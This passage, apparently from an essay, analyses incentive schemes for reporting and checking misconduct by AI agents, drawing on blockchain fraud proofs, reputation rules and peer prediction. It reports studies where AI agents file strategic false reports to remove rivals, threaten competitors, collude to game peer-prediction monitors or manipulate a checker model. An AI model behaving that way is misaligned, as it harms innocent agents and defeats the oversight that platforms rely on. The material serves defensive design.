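Because the deposit is fixed but the penalties vary, weak accusations pay better the more serious they are. A bot can lose up to 15% of its stake for clogging the network and up to 90% for taking part in an attack. If it has staked 10,000 FORT, a successful accuser gets at most 1,200 FORT for the minor charge and 7,200 for the serious one. The accuser therefore needs a 45% chance of success to break even on a clogging charge, but only a 12% chance on an attack charge. curl's bug bounty had the same problem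 when its top prize encouraged people to call every flaw critical. A deposit proportional to the possible reward would make the break-even chance the same for both charges.

Forta also returns the deposit if the two parties settle. An accuser could therefore demand a private payment and withdraw without losing anything, like the English informers who threatened lawsuits for money.

### The verifier's dilemma

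These procedures start only after someone has checked a result. Suppose checking a result costs $5 and catching a false one pays $500. If a fraction *q* of results are false, a checker expects to earn 500*q* − 5 dollars per result checked, which is positive only when *q* is above 1%. As in Agarwal and colleagues' model of auditing, people who care only about money stop checking when fraud is rarer than that, and fraud then rises until checking pays again. A system that pays only for catches therefore needs some fraud to keep its checkers, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

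Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate the equilibrium between proposers and checkers. If a proposer gains $2,000 from an undetected fraud but forfeits $500 to the checker when caught, cheating stops being profitable once checkers examine 80% of results. In equilibrium, 1% of results are false and a fifth of those go undetected, so one result in 500 is an undetected fraud.

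Doubling both the deposit and the reward to $1,000 reduces the share of results that are false and unnoticed only from one in 500 to one in 600. Fraud falls to 0.5%, but checkers then need to examine only two thirds of results to deter it.

Landis reaches a similar conclusion, but the worked example exaggerates the problem. It assumes that checking costs 1/24 of the deposit, catching a cheat pays half the deposit, and proposers cheat 30% of the time. Checking every result would then be very profitable, so fraud couldn't stay that high. With the same cost and reward, it settles at about 8%.

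Adding checkers can make attempted fraud more common, because the checkers have to share the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with a $1 checking cost, a $1 million deposit and $1 billion to steal. A single checker examines 99.9% of results, while each of 12 checkers examines only 44%. The chance that nobody examines a given result is about 0.1% in both cases, but attempted fraud is nearly six times as common with 12 checkers. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

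Fraud may well be rarer than the model predicts, because some people check for reasons the model leaves out. Heavy users of a rollup, for example, want to know that their own money is safe. A platform that depends on such people should find out how many there are.

### Paying for attention

One remedy is for the designer to plant false results. If 0.2% of results are really false, the designer can plant enough to bring the total to slightly more than 1%. Out of 1,000 results, about two are real frauds and eight are planted. A checker spends $5,000 examining them all and collects $5,000 for the ten catches. The designer has to supply $4,000 of that, since no cheat forfeited a deposit for the planted ones. The money goes only to checkers who found something, but planting doesn't make checking cheaper. Landis warns that if only certain proposers plant mistakes, checkers may examine only those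 proposers' results.

Landis also suggests hiding rewards, called "Easter eggs", in correct results, where a checker can find them only by searching properly. The average reward must at least cover the cost of the search. This method doesn't require any result to be false, but a checker could learn to look only for the eggs.

Random checks by the blockchain itself work poorly when a cheat has much more to gain than to lose. In Landis's model, the blockchain has to check a fraction *z*/(*z* + *s*) of results to deter cheating, where *z* is the cheat's gain and *s* is the deposit. If the gain is 24 times the deposit, it has to check 96% of results.

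Testing whether checkers are paying attention is cheaper. In Mamageishvili and Felten's design, a checker must respond to a small random share of results. Whether it must respond to a particular result depends on the correct result and a secret shared with the proposer, so the checker can't find out without computing the result. It loses its deposit if it doesn't respond when it should.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, turned the idea into a detailed protocol, the Randomized Attention Test or RAT. Each posted result is a fingerprint made by combining two smaller fingerprints. The blockchain occasionally picks a checker and asks for those two, which the checker will have if it did the computation. With *N* checkers, staying attentive pays when

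cost of checking ≤ (chance of a test / *N*) × penalty

Lee assumes a checker spends $600 a month, or about $0.139 for each ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods, or about one every two and a half days, is enough to keep them at work. Each checker then faces a test roughly every 25 days. The paper gives 75 days, which doesn't match its other figures. A checker that did nothing for 25 days would save about $500, roughly the amount of the penalty.

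Passing a test shows only that the checker had the right fingerprints, which a diligent colleague may have shared, not that it could win a dispute. Lee points to the rollup Kroma, where misconfigured software caused trouble in 2024.

**Penalties for missed fraud.** A protocol can also fine checkers that miss a fraud. If the checker in the $5 example loses $500 for each missed fraud, the break-even rate falls from 1% to 5/(500 + 500), or 0.5%.

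For an AI critic, such a fine also changes the threshold for accusing. If silence about a real fault loses *L*, the critic does best to accuse when

*p* > *S* / (*R* + *L* + *S*)

With the earlier $50 reward and $13 stake, a $50 fine for missed faults lowers the threshold from 0.21 to about 0.12, so the judge gets more false alarms. The designer has to double the stake to about $26 to restore the threshold. The fine also falls on critics that examined the action carefully and made an honest mistake. The platform can impose it only for faults that it later discovers.

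### Accusing yourself

A cheater can collect the reward for catching its own cheating. In *Hollow Victory*, Lee describes a proposer that posts a false result and waits. If an honest challenger objects, the proposer also objects from a second account and makes sure this second dispute finishes first, so the second account collects the reward. If the protocol pays a share α of the deposit *D* to the winner, the proposer loses only (1 − α)*D*, and the honest challenger gets nothing for its work.

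Suppose a fraud brings in $5,000 if nobody notices, and somebody notices 90% of the time. On average, the proposer can expect:

| Deposit | What happens to it when the fraud is caught | Proposer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | An honest challenger receives it | −$400 |
| $1,000 | The proposer's second account receives it | +$500 |
| $1,000 | Half is burned, and the second account receives the rest | +$50 |
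| $2,000 | Half is burned, and the second account receives the rest | −$400 |

Burning part of the deposit restores the deterrent only if the burned part is large enough on its own, so a designer should count only that part when calculating what a cheat stands to lose.

On Forta, a bot developer facing a penalty of 9,000 FORT could get a friend to file the accusation first and recover up to 7,200, if the arbiters didn't notice. Ethereum now has a mild version of this weakness. According to eth2book.info, the initial penalty was meant to make it costly for validators to get themselves slashed. Since the Pectra upgrade, the reward for reporting has equaled that penalty, so a validator can recover the whole amount if an accomplice puts the report in a block. The validator still faces the later penalties and removal from the network.

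A proposer may not need a second account. Lee shows that it could auction the right to finish first among honest challengers, who would bid close to the full reward. If the winner receives the whole $1,000 deposit and five bidders' valuations are spread over a $30 range, the proposer loses only about $10. But this attack looks harder than Lee suggests. Lee says bidders will join if the winner's average gain, $5 here, exceeds the cost of entering. Each bidder has only a one in five chance of winning, so entering is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.

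Lee suggests holding the reward until every challenge to the same result has finished, then dividing it by a rule fixed in advance. Challengers could instead submit sealed objections and open them later, so that the proposer can't see one coming and act first. Sealing requires extra transactions, and the sealed message may itself be a sign that something is wrong.

### Paying more than one challenger

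Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether a protocol can meet two goals at once. The first is that honest challengers should not expect to lose money when there is a fraud. The second is that a cheat and any challengers working for it should together lose at least a set fraction of the deposit.

If only one challenger gets paid, the outcome depends on who controls the order of challenges:

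- If the cheat sells the first place, its accomplice can outbid everyone, because the money goes back to the cheat. Honest challengers never win and lose whatever they spent on checking.
- If an outsider sells the first place, challengers bid away nearly the whole reward, and the winner can't recover the cost of checking.
- If the order is random, each challenger has an equal chance, so the reward has to grow with their number. With $5 to check a result and $20 to go through a dispute, ten challengers need a reward of $70, and 1,000 need $5,020.

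Their solution is to burn part of the deposit and split the rest equally among everyone who submits a valid challenge. In an example with a $1,000 deposit, four of the ten challengers work for the cheat, and the cheat's side must lose at least 80% of the deposit. Each challenger spends $25, so the payout must total at least $250 to cover their costs. The cheat's side gets back 40% of any payout, so the payout can't exceed $500. If the payout is $400, each challenger receives $40 and the cheat's side loses $840.

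Paying everyone removes the race to be first, but it doesn't save money. By the same formulas, the ten challengers need $250 if they all go through a dispute and $70 if a fair draw picks one of them. An AI platform that runs its own reporting system and doesn't sell places in the queue could collect sealed accusations and draw a winner at random. It would still have to burn part of the deposit, because the accused might win the draw.

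The equal split also depends on fewer than half of the challengers working for the cheat. Software agents can open accounts cheaply. If the accused controlled 90 of 100 accounts, it would get back $360 of a $400 payout, and each honest challenger would get $4. Requiring a deposit from each account wouldn't help, because all 100 accusations would be true and the platform would return every deposit. The platform would need to know which accounts belong to the same operator.

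### Using these methods with AI critics

Some accusations against AI agents are as easy to check as a double signature. A program can tell whether an agent spent more than its limit, or quoted words that don't appear in the file it cites, provided the platform keeps the records itself. Critics can make such accusations without putting up a stake, and a small reward is enough if searching for violations takes little work.

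Most misconduct by AI agents can't be reduced to one step that a program can execute. When Claude filled in the Philadelphia police form, the record showed exactly what it did. Whether that broke its instructions depended on whether a false tip counts as "anything destructive", and repeatedly halving the record would not settle that. In other cases the fault lies in a combination of steps. An agent may have permission to read a customer's file and to send email, but not to email the file to a stranger.

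Narrowing can still save the judge time. The platform can require the critic to name the actions and the rule, and let the accused point to any other relevant part of the record. If this cut investigations on the example platform from 20 minutes to five, the designer would want the critic to report suspicions above 18% instead of 21%, and the stake would fall from $13 to about $11. The earlier adjustments for the judge's error rates would still apply.

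Ethereum's rule that penalties grow when many validators offend together is risky to copy. Fifty operators may run critics built on the same model, and one flaw in that model could make them all raise the same false alarm on the same day. Under the rule, they would be penalized as if they had coordinated an attack.

Planted faults carry over much better, because the platform knows the right answer in advance even when the fault is a matter of judgment. In the running example, the accurate critic stops searching if each examination costs 40 cents. With its 90% recall, two planted violations a day would earn it another $90 a day on average, enough to make searching worthwhile again. Raising the reward and stake by a little over a fifth would have a similar effect for slightly less money, but planted faults also measure recall. After three months the platform would have planted 180 of them,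 enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about four or five percentage points. Randomly auditing 2% of the unflagged actions over the same period would turn up only about two missed violations.

Attention tests are less informative for AI critics. A platform could ask a critic which file an agent changed last. If skipping an action saves the critic's operator 40 cents and the penalty for failing the test is $50, the platform would need to ask on 0.8% of actions to cancel the saving. But a critic can find the file name with a simple search, without considering whether the change was allowed. A planted violation tests that judgment directly.

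The planted violations have to look like real ones, and they must not cause harm or damage a real agent's reputation. The platform can attribute them to fictitious agents, as long as critics can't tell that the names are fictitious. It also has to keep the list of planted violations secret. If it plants two a day and pays $50 for each one reported, anyone who obtained the list could earn $100 a day without examining any actions, and would appear to have perfect recall.

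## Stopping agents from using reports against rivals

Planted violations test whether a critic can find faults, but they don't help against a capable critic that accuses innocent competitors. A strategic false accusation is one that an agent makes because it harms the accused, whether or not the agent believes the accusation. The earlier formulas gave the stake that would deter a calculating rival. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether AI agents make such accusations without being told to, and which rules limit the damage.

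### Three simulated competitions

Their agents compete in three environments:

- **Marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each write posts for an assigned product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for their favorite post, and an agent's votes are its reward. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, ban deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Agents meet in pairs and answer the same user request, and five simulated users pick the winner. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
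- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The fish reproduce, but if fewer than 100 remain, the fishery closes for everyone. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Any agent can report another and give a reason. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the run. Runs last up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with eight random seeds.

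Half of the agents in each run were bad. The researchers fine-tuned some of these on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to fishing, marketing or reports, and trained the good agents in those runs on good advice and secure code. They made the other bad agents with prompts. One told agents to win at all costs, another hinted that reports could eliminate competitors, and the third told them outright to use reports that way.

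At first the platform removed everyone who was reported. In marketing and chatbots, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. One reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

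"Unprompted" needs a qualification for the chatbots, because their instructions told every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and, alongside that, whether its last opponent deserved a report. But the good agents read the same instructions, so the wording doesn't explain why the bad ones filed more false reports.

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. Removing any marketing competitor frees up votes, whether or not that competitor broke a rule, but in the fishery, overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so violators are the most useful agents to remove. Fishery agents also see how much each of the others caught, which makes violators easier to identify. But agents prompted to win at all costs had the same information and filed so many false reports that most of the agents were gone within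 three rounds.

Some of the "false" reports may have been true. A report counted as false if GPT-5-mini, the model that labeled violations, hadn't flagged the accused agent. GPT-5-mini's labels matched a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents, but it missed 20% to 24% of the violators the stronger model found.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules:

1. **Naive:** remove anyone who is reported.
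2. **Checked:** a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. **Backfire:** make the same check, but remove the reporter if the report fails.
4. **RepVote:** keep a reputation for each reporter, and run the check only when the reputations of an agent's accusers add up to a set total.
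5. **EscRepVote:** do the same, but make each false report damage the reporter's reputation more than the last one did.

Each rule was scored using a curve that plots the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds. The score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would give over the same range, so random removal scores 1. A rule that always removes violators three times as fast as compliant agents scores 3.

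| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
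| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

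Backfire has the highest score against agents prompted to misbehave (6.83) and the lowest score in the table (0.72, worse than removing agents at random). Both scores come from the chatbots, and only the type of bad agent differs. When bad agents flood the platform with false reports, removing the reporter gets rid of them quickly. When they don't, Backfire mostly removes good agents that made a mistake or whose correct report the small model failed to confirm. If the checker rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports, Backfire removes that agent after 20 reports on average.

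EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It also used less computing for checks than Checked in eight settings. It is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. A designer who finds that false reports are rare could check each report instead, since Checked did best in marketing and chatbots against agents that were only told to win.

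Small differences in the table mean little. In the first setting, the same version of EscRepVote scored 2.76 with eight seeds and 3.40 in a separate test with four. The score also doesn't measure how many violators a rule removes. A rule that steadily removes violators three times as fast scores 3 whether it removes 60% of them or 3%.

The scoring is somewhat unfair to Backfire. An agent counts as a violator only if it broke one of the environment's rules, and the marketing rules cover advertisements, not reports. Removing an agent that wrote honest posts but lied in its reports about competitors therefore counts as a mistake. EscRepVote leaves such an agent in the market and only ignores its reports.

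None of these results shows that a penalty deters false reports. The instructions told agents that a report could get its target banned, but didn't mention any consequence for the reporter. The rules worked by filtering reports and removing agents. Announcing the penalty might not change much. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where AI merchants invent product features and lose sales when customers complain. When the prompt explained this link, about half of the features that merchants added were still invented. A short reminder to watch their ratings and sales, sent only after a rating had dropped, cut the share to between 6% and 31%, depending on the model.

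### How a reporter's reputation changes

RepVote starts every reporter off as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one. After *u* more reports that the checker upholds and *w* that it rejects, the reporter's reputation is

(2 + *u*) / (3 + *u* + *w*)

A newcomer has a reputation of 2/3. The platform adds up the reputations of everyone who accuses an agent and runs the check when the total reaches 2/3, so one newcomer's report is enough. A reporter whose reputation has dropped to 0.5 needs somebody else to report the same agent or has to report it again.

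An abuser can keep its reputation up by mixing valid reports with false ones. To see how many false reports it can afford, replace *w* in the formula with a general penalty *P*. The reputation stays at 2/3 or higher when

3(2 + *u*) ≥ 2(3 + *u* + *P*), which simplifies to *u* ≥ 2*P*

RepVote sets *P* equal to *w*, so two valid reports offset each false one. Tripling the penalty raises this to six. In EscRepVote, the penalty is 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on, for a total of 3*w*(*w* + 1)/2. It takes six valid reports to offset the first false one and 60 to offset the tenth.

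| Penalty for false reports | Valid reports needed to offset *w* false ones | False reports possible in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 2*w* | 100 |
| Three times the weight | 6*w* | 43 |
| Escalating | 3*w*(*w* + 1) | 10 |

The last column counts the false reports that an abuser can file while its reputation is high enough to trigger a check alone. For *N* reports, the numbers are roughly *N*/3, *N*/7 and the square root of *N*/3. With 3,000 reports, an abuser could file about 1,000 false ones under equal weighting but only about 32 under escalation.

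These false reports still have to get past the checker. If it wrongly upholds one in ten, ten false reports remove about one innocent agent, and 100 remove about ten. Each upheld false report also counts as valid, which improves the abuser's reputation.

### What escalation does to honest reporters

Consider an honest reporter that is wrong 5% of the time. After 190 valid reports and 10 false ones, its penalty is 3 × 10 × 11/2, or 165, and its reputation is

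(2 + 190) / (3 + 190 + 165) ≈ 0.54

This is below its starting reputation of 0.67, even though 95% of its reports were right. Its reputation first drops below the starting level after about 120 reports, then reaches 0.44 after 300 and 0.20 after 1,000. The reputation of any reporter with a constant error rate eventually falls toward zero, because its valid reports grow in proportion to its total reports while the penalty grows with the square of that total.

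The reporter also has little chance of recovering. After ten errors it needs 330 valid reports to get back to 0.67, so it would have to file another 140 without a mistake. At a 5% error rate, the chance of that is less than one in 1,000.

A 15-round simulation is too short to show this. An agent that files one report per round and makes one mistake finishes with a reputation of 0.80, higher than it started. EscRepVote therefore looks so good partly because the simulation is short.

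On the example platform, escalation would cut the accurate critic's reputation to about 0.07 after a single day of nine correct accusations and nine false alarms. Even equal weighting would pull it down toward 0.5, too low for the critic to trigger a check alone. The threshold of 2/3 effectively requires two thirds of a critic's accusations to be right, but the designer wanted to hear any suspicion above 21%. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 under equal weighting would let this critic still trigger checks alone, but an abuser could then file almost four false reports for each valid one.

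### Forgetting and forgiving

One remedy is to let old reports expire. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) argues that permanent records would give a participant with a long history of good behavior little reason to keep behaving well, and would prevent one that had a run of network trouble from ever returning. In its scheme, records of bad behavior fade more slowly than records of good behavior.

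If EscRepVote counted only a reporter's last 50 reports, the honest reporter with a 5% error rate would have at least its starting reputation about three quarters of the time, however long it worked. It would fall below that only when it made four or more errors in those 50. But an abuser could file 24 false reports in its first 300, rather than 10, and continue at that rate indefinitely.

An abuser can also behave well until its record clears. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) simulated attackers that alternate between good and bad behavior. They quickly regained trust after each attack when the trust score was an average that favored recent behavior. Giving more weight to past low scores kept their trust low and let it recover only over a long period of good behavior.

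The platform could instead forgive a normal number of errors. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues simulated, even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. Their penalty is proportional to

max(0, complaint rate − allowance)

so a seller whose complaints stay within the allowance loses nothing. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalties. (One of those five was the same rule without the allowance, which did worst.)

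A seller can exploit the allowance by lying just enough to stay within it. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller who did this perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The AI merchants they told to try this lied far too much and lost their reputations, but misled 24% to 35% of buyers in the process.

For reports, a platform could excuse errors up to 10% of a reporter's total and apply the escalating penalty only to the excess. The honest reporter with a 5% error rate would then rarely lose anything. But an abuser could file about 39 false reports in 300, nearly as many as under the fixed threefold penalty. The platform also has to know what error rate is normal. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only while honest sellers are the largest group.

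Half of the accurate critic's accusations on the example platform fail, so an allowance of 10% wouldn't protect it from penalties. An allowance of 50% would, but it would also protect an abuser that files a false report for every valid one. When violations are this rare, a platform can't tell honest mistakes from abuse by looking at a reporter's error rate.

The targets of a critic's false alarms are more informative. Suppose a critic's competitors make up 10% of the agents it examines, but six of its ten false alarms are against them. If its errors were random, this would happen about once in 7,000 times. The critic may have an innocent reason to examine competitors more closely, such as knowing their business best, so the platform should compare the critic's false alarms against each company with the number of that company's actions it examined. Ye and Steinhardt suggest a similar idea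 for future work, treating a report against a direct rival differently from one against a distant agent.

### Deposits against defamation

A deposit is at risk with every report, however good the reporter's record and however new its account. In the system that Liu and colleagues propose for reporting collusion, the reward grows with the number of agents named but the deposit doesn't. A false report that names *m* agents is therefore unprofitable only when

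*a* < 1/(*m* + 1)

where *a* is the chance that the system's manager accepts it. That is 50% for one agent, 20% for the four in the earlier example and 10% for nine. Unless long lists are harder to get accepted, the rule encourages accusers to add names. Charging a deposit for each agent named would keep the figure at 50%.

The argument assumes that the manager is honest and that agents care only about their payoffs and gain nothing from defamation except the reward. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that wants a competitor removed. The manager also has to reject nearly all false reports. Liu and colleagues assume a small limit on *a* but don't measure it. In their simulations with one true report and two false ones, the manager accepted exactly one report every time.

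The manager accepts a report only if the accused agents later behave as the whistleblower predicted. If colluders hear about a true report, they can call off their plan, and the whistleblower loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that colluders will have taken deposits from one another, and that the whistleblower would receive the deposits of those who withdraw. This helps only if the group took such deposits and somebody enforces the payment.

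Their system protects reporters from retaliation by hiding their identities even from the manager, but it might still allow them to build reputations. Each report carries a code computed only from the reporter's secret key, so every report from the same agent has the same code. The manager uses the code to reject duplicates, which, as described, would limit each agent to one report. A platform could instead use the code to keep a record of an anonymous reporter's successes and failures.

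### Accusers that work together

Several accusations are strong evidence only if the accusers reached them separately. An accusation from the weak critic in the running example is right about 15% of the time. If three equally good critics made their errors independently and all accused the same agent, they would be right about 98% of the time. If the three were copies of one model that always made the same mistakes, they would still be right only about 15% of the time.

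EscRepVote adds accusers' reputations together, so a group of discredited agents can trigger a check that none of them could trigger alone. If each accuser has made one false report, two of them are enough. The number rises to four after two false reports each, and to seven after three. Those numbers are easy to reach when 32 of a platform's 64 agents are bad. The checker can still reject the group's accusation, but each extra check is another chance for it to make a mistake. Ye and Steinhardt's proofs cover only a single reporter with a constant share of false reports, and they say that coordinated attacks might still defeat the rule. Some bad agents in their tests asked others to report a third party, but this was rare, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test organized groups.

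Requiring several accusations before acting can also weaken each one. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) analyzes accusers who want to speak up only if others do too. Each report then depends partly on what the accuser expects others to do, which makes it less credible. Some institutions keep accusations secret until enough have arrived, so that nobody has to come forward alone. The paper finds that the problem can persist even then, because an accuser may still not know how many reports a conviction will take.

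Related experiments have studied conversation rather than formal reporting. *GroupGuard* (2026) models "targeted suppression", in which several agents keep questioning one victim, whether or not the victim is right, until the others stop trusting it. The attackers can only persuade, so they can't remove anybody. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decide whether to cooperate with one another after reading public gossip. Two attackers never cooperated, but praised each other and spread false criticism. With most of the models tested, the ordinary agents compared the reports, discounted the invented ones and ended up better off than the attackers. This was a mild test, however, because there were only two attackers and the other agents could see for themselves that the attackers didn't cooperate.

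*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger conspiracies, in which three of ten agents try to push a group toward a wrong answer. Its system limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, and it examines every new answer however good the agent's record is. On competition mathematics, the group got 62% of the problems right under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. On programming tasks with attackers that first built up a good reputation, the system beat the best alternative in five of eight cases, by at most three percentage points, and tied in two.

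A reporting platform could copy the limit by counting accusations from one model or one operator as a single accusation. It would need a reliable list of which agents share a model or operator. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this list, but conspirators have a strong incentive to register under different names.

### Threats, and attacks on the judge

An agent can benefit from threatening to report a rival, even if it never files the report. In the fishery, some of Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents threatened to report competitors to gain leverage, and in marketing some tried to intimidate competitors. The researchers describe these cases as rare and didn't test a remedy.

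Suppose an innocent agent would lose $1,000 if the platform removed it, and the judge upholds 10% of false accusations. A false report would then cost the agent $100 on average. With the earlier $50 reward and $18 stake, filing that report would cost the accuser only about $11 on average, so a threat to file it unless the agent pays $90 is fairly believable. If the victim pays, the accuser keeps its reputation and deposit. A platform has to treat the threat itself as a violation and give victims a way to submit the message as evidence.

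A false accusation can also help a rival before any verdict, just as a suspension during an inquiry can. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines AI agents that damage correct work when somebody falsely accuses them of a mistake. In its tests, the agent cannot access the evidence that would refute the accusation, and the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The platform can reduce this risk by sending accusations to the judge first and keeping a copy of the disputed work.

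Agents can also target the judge. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the small checking model reads the accuser's reason, and two of the prompts told bad agents to make their reports look reasonable. This tested ordinary excuses, but Ye and Steinhardt list the lack of text designed to manipulate the checker as a limitation. The accused could also try such manipulation, since the checker reads its posts too. A platform could run the check again without the accuser's reason and send the case to a stronger judge if the results differ.

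Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a cheating judge in a simulated town where agents belonged to three organizations, one of them dishonest. A cheating central host upheld all 55 false reports, and each one led to a penalty for an innocent agent from one of the other two organizations. When the same reports went to an honest organization that kept its own records, it found no evidence of a crime and upheld none. No stake or reputation rule would have helped under the cheating host, because the host would have recorded every false report as a success.

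## Paying critics when no verdict will come

Many accusations never reach a judge. On the example platform, the weak critic's 58 accusations a day would take 19.5 hours to investigate, so one person working eight hours could settle only 24 of them. Other accusations stay open because whether the rule was broken is a matter of judgment. If a platform forbids agents to alarm users needlessly, two careful reviewers can disagree about the same message, and nothing that happens later will show who was right. Deposits and scores against known outcomes don't work in either situation.

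Peer prediction pays a critic according to how well its report predicts another critic's report on the same item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for product reviews and similar ratings, which often can't be checked against an independent fact.

### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest version pays two critics $1 each whenever their reports match. Suppose both have the weak critic's 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate, and err independently. They agree on 82% of violations and 90.5% of acceptable actions, or about 90.4% of all actions, so each earns $904 a day. Two critics that never accuse anyone always agree, so each earns $1,000 a day without examining anything.

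A critic that has done the work also has a reason to hide what it found. Most of these critics' suspicions are false alarms. When one critic suspects an action, there is only an 18% chance that the other will accuse it too, so the first does better on average by staying silent.

Miller and colleagues therefore turn each report into a prediction. The platform predicts an 18% chance that critic B will accuse an action if critic A accuses it, and a 5% chance if A stays silent. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score A on how well that prediction matches B's actual report. Under the Brier score, a critic with a suspicion expects to lose 0.148 points by reporting it and 0.165 by hiding it, so it does better by being honest as long as the other critic is honest.

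But if both critics always stay silent, the platform's 5% prediction is close to the truth every time. Each critic then loses about 0.003 points per action, compared with 0.054 for an honest pair, and neither gains by speaking up alone. The platform also needs to know in advance the base rate and the critics' error rates, which are hard to measure without verdicts.

### Subtracting agreement on different items

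Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this problem for crowd workers and for students who grade one another. Applied to critics, their method gives critic A a point if A and critic B give the same report on an action. A loses a point if its report on a second action matches B's report on a third. Matches between reports on different actions can't come from both critics seeing the same fault, so they measure how often the two would agree anyway.

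Critics that never accuse always match, on shared and unrelated actions alike, so they earn zero. Critics that accuse at random earn zero on average. The honest pair matches on 90.4% of shared actions and 89.0% of unrelated ones, so each critic earns about 0.014 points per action, or 14 points a day. The difference comes from the few actions that both critics accuse, about 10.6 a day when chance alone would produce 3.4.

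Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no critic gains by changing its behavior alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium rewards the critics more. If each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trustworthy reporter, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium.

The margin almost disappears when faults are rare. With *r* and *f* standing once more for the critics' recall and false-alarm rate, each critic expects to earn

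2*b*(1 − *b*)(*r* − *f*)²

points per action. Dasgupta and Ghosh let the operator multiply all payments by a constant to cover the critics' effort. If an examination costs 40 cents, as in the earlier example, the constant has to be large:

| Base rate | Points per action | Value of a point that covers the examination |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.130 | $3 |
| 1% | 0.014 | $28 |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | $277 |

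Large payments make collusion attractive. Two critics could agree to accuse every action with an even serial number. Their reports would always match on the same action but only half the time on different ones, earning each critic 0.5 points per action. At $28 a point, each would make $14,000 a day without examining anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that critics don't know whom they will be compared with, but not knowing offers little protection if one operator runs most of the critics.

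The rule also encourages weak accusations. Critic A gains by accusing whenever B is more likely than usual to accuse the same action, which happens whenever A's suspicion exceeds the 1% base rate. The designer wanted critics to accuse only when their suspicion exceeded 21%. Replacing both weak critics with the accurate ones, which make nine false alarms a day instead of 49.5, would raise the critics' pay by only 10%. Charging about 0.34 points per accusation would raise the threshold to 21%, and the weak critics would then do best to stay silent, as they did under the $13 stake.

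### Tokens for monitoring each other

A group based partly at the University of Nottingham applied peer prediction to communities such as Wikipedia, whose standards need interpretation. In the scheme that Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, describe, agents need tokens to post and earn them by monitoring other agents' posts:

1. The system draws a committee at random from volunteers, with an even number of members.
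2. Each member votes on whether the post is acceptable. The post appears only if more than half accept it.
3. A member who disagrees with the committee's decision pays the author one token.
4. If the committee rejects the post, the author pays each member who voted to reject it slightly less than (1 − *b*)/*b* tokens.

With a base rate of 1% and a committee of ten members who are each wrong 10% of the time, that payment is about 98 tokens. A member who rejects everything without reading wins 98 tokens on about 1% of posts and loses one token on nearly all the others, and so breaks even almost exactly. A member who accepts everything loses a little. A member who reads the posts earns about 0.8 tokens per post.

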